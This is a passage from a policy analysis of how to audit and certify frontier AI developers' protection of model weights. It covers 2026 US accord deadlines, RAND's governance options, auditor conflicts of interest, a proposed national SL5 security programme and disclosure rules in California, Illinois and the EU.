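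The companies met officials again on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start a month before the minimum standards are agreed. The companies could still add weight security to those standards. The officials belong to a task force led by the Director of National Intelligence, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the task force will publish its findings on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days after Trump announced it on 4 October, which would be about 1 February.

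Under a separate federal scheme, set out in an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* explains that agencies use a classified benchmark to measure how well the model can hack. This review doesn't certify that the developer's servers are well guarded. The order does require protections against leaks and insiders while the government has access. If that access ever includes a copy of the weights, an assessor should add the government's copy to the developer's inventory.

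### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to govern the security of frontier AI in their 2025 RAND report. Three are certification or compliance schemes, and the last relies on cooperation:

| Option | Who would run it | How it verifies security | If a developer falls short | Security achieved, in RAND's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | A new institute in the Commerce Department, created by Congress | Audits, inspections in person, incident and quarterly risk reports, whistleblowers, independent government penetration tests | Penalties, suspension of operations, public disclosure | High |
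| Authorisation for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP | Incident reports, vulnerability scans, periodic third-party audits | Loss of the authorisation | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium | The same three | Loss of the certificate, public disclosure | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer | No common check, though developers could get more access to government testers | Nothing formal | Low |

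RAND rates the federal scheme higher than the industry one mainly because the government can set strict rules for its most sensitive work, while a consortium may weaken its rules to keep its members. Either scheme could lose developers if its requirements were too strict. The first option would cover every high-risk developer, at the highest cost to the industry.

RAND calls the designs illustrative, and a consortium could require attack tests. EU rules already make some banks hire testers. A consortium would find it much harder to supply people who know how a foreign intelligence service works, which is the main reason to use government testers.

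Existing American rules are partial versions of these options. Section 1513 is closest to the second. The accord, which lets each company pick its auditor, is closest to the fourth. Illinois has a binding law, as in the first option, but it relies on private auditors and doesn't require attack tests.

Mitch and colleagues studied seven existing compliance regimes and concluded that a scheme needs capable leadership, clear requirements, verification and enforcement, and works less well if any of these is weak. The accord has the beginnings of verification but no formal penalty for violations.

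### Who could sign the certificate

Accounting firms are used to sampling records, documenting evidence and refusing to sign off, but they would probably have to hire or subcontract people who can attack a training cluster. Expertise is scarce everywhere. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay until 2028 as time for the field to build the auditing skills the Illinois law will need.

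Specialist security firms already have many of those skills, but the same few firms often advise developers, test their security and help write the standards. A firm that designed a developer's weight storage has a reason not to find flaws in it, so the certifier should be a firm that did not work on the defences.

An industry body could pool the cost of testers and get realistic advice from the engineers who would have to follow its rules. RAND thinks companies might follow the rules more sincerely if they felt a sense of ownership. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so each member would be voting on standards that it or its closest rivals might fail. Industry approval also doesn't guarantee strict checking, since the payment card industry's approved scanners passed an insecure test shop.

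A government agency knows the most about real attackers and need not depend on developers for fees, but it has its own conflicts of interest. The same government may be buying the developer's models, or its industrial policy may depend on the developer's success. An intelligence agency that gets in through an unknown software flaw may also prefer to keep the flaw secret for its own operations, leaving the developer unable to fix it. Foreign customers might reasonably distrust such an agency's certification.

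There is also a dispute over which part of government should oversee AI. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge, "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). She co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would place oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led framework.

An accounting firm and an unconnected testing firm could together check a claim that the weights can resist theft by criminals and insiders, and the accounting firm would sign the certificate. If the claim covers theft by states, the government would have to supply testers and intelligence. A civilian body could then sign, so that the testers do not also decide what the public is told about the system.

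### What Irregular's disclosure covers

*AI Security Priorities* discloses a specialist firm's conflicts of interest in unusual detail. Gekker and colleagues state that Irregular sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to frontier developers and governments. Co-authors Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo co-founded the company and own part of it. The disclosure statement lists four recommendations that match services Irregular sells, including specifications for top-level red-team tests and protocols for auditing AI companies. Irregular may benefit financially if others adopt them.

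Outside experts ranked the priorities, but Irregular's staff helped design the questions, and the choice of questions can influence a ranking even when respondents have nothing to gain. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the recommendations also cover such monitoring.

RAND sent the paper to reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome and gave them the disclosure before they started. It asked them whether the method could systematically favour the conflicted authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. These safeguards are better than those for most industry papers and make serious distortion less likely, but they don't settle whether Irregular should certify developers against a standard its founders helped shape. Lahav also co-wrote the RAND study that defined the security levels. If Irregular tested a developer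 for SL3, people from one small group would have defined the level, argued for the test and been paid to carry it out.

The field is so small that excluding everyone with a connection to the developer might leave nobody competent. A workable compromise is for one organisation to write the standard, another to carry out the test attack and a third to sign the certificate. Each would publish how much the developer has paid it over the past few years.

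### A national effort towards SL5

Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the market will not produce enough security. A developer bears only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model. For instance, if a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. A company may also fall behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they don't.

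His proposal is for the White House to coordinate a programme of two to three years across the defence, energy and commerce departments, the intelligence agencies and research funders. It has five parts:

- **Software.** Agencies would share methods for auditing code with developers, and fund ways to rewrite insecure software automatically and prove mathematically that it is correct.
- **Hardware.** The government would release some of its anti-tamper technology to chip companies, pay for research and trace where components come from.
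- **People.** Agencies would develop screening for staff with access to sensitive systems. Nevo cites the rules for nuclear plants as a legal precedent.
- **Buildings.** Small pilot sites that only run finished models would come first. Full-scale data centres would follow, owned by the government and operated with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.
- **Operations.** Intelligence agencies would warn developers about threats, and government teams would attack strategically important AI systems every three months.

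The last part matters most for certification. The National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA would test developers' defenses using unknown software flaws, break-ins, deception and insiders' credentials. Nevo thinks commercial testers "cannot replicate" some of these techniques. Developers would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

Four such tests a year would still be too few to show that the probability of theft is low. If testers failed to steal the weights in all twelve tests of a three-year programme, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on their success rate would be 22 per cent, assuming that neither the system nor their methods changed. The tests would be more useful for finding routes to the weights that nobody else can find.

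Nevo wants the country to have the option of using SL5 without necessarily using it, and argues that building the tools does not in itself slow AI progress. That is plausible for research into chips and software, but moving a company's daily research into an SL5 facility would probably slow that research down. The proposed tests also might not be independent, because government teams would be attacking data centres that the government owns, so somebody outside those agencies would have to sign any certificate.

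### How much to publish

An assessor can often publish who attacked the system and how far they got without revealing the route they took, especially after the developer has closed that route and testers have tried it again.

California and Illinois have different rules about what becomes public. Under SB 53, developers may redact their frameworks to protect cybersecurity, trade secrets and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In Illinois, Greenberg Traurig reports, the public gets a summary of the audit's findings and a redacted report within 30 days of the report's delivery. A company can install patches in 30 days, but if it has to redesign its backup system, it will probably still be working on it when the summary appears. The redactions must therefore hide the route an attacker could take until the redesign is finished.

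Some weaknesses stay unfixed for years. If testers defeat an accelerator's memory protection, for example, the developer may have to wait for the next generation of chips to fix it. In that case, the assessor can lower the certified level without giving the reason. A thief may guess the reason, but leaving the level unchanged would let customers rely on a claim that the assessor knows is false.

The federal pre-release review keeps everything secret, so customers don't know which tests the government ran, what counted as a pass or how two models compare. Campus Technology acknowledges that a published benchmark for hacking could help attackers improve their own systems. Five Democratic senators asked in August for a public framework, and for an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary. The sample certificate similarly combines public text with confidential annexes.

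The EU's approach creates a different risk, because the AI Office could end up with an account of every signatory's defences, which would itself be worth stealing. Signatories give the office a description of all their security measures, redacted only where national security law requires it, along with any outside security reviews that confidentiality rules let them share. The Code lets the office specify a secure channel for these reports. For the most sensitive pages, the office could instead send staff to read them at the developer's premises without taking copies.
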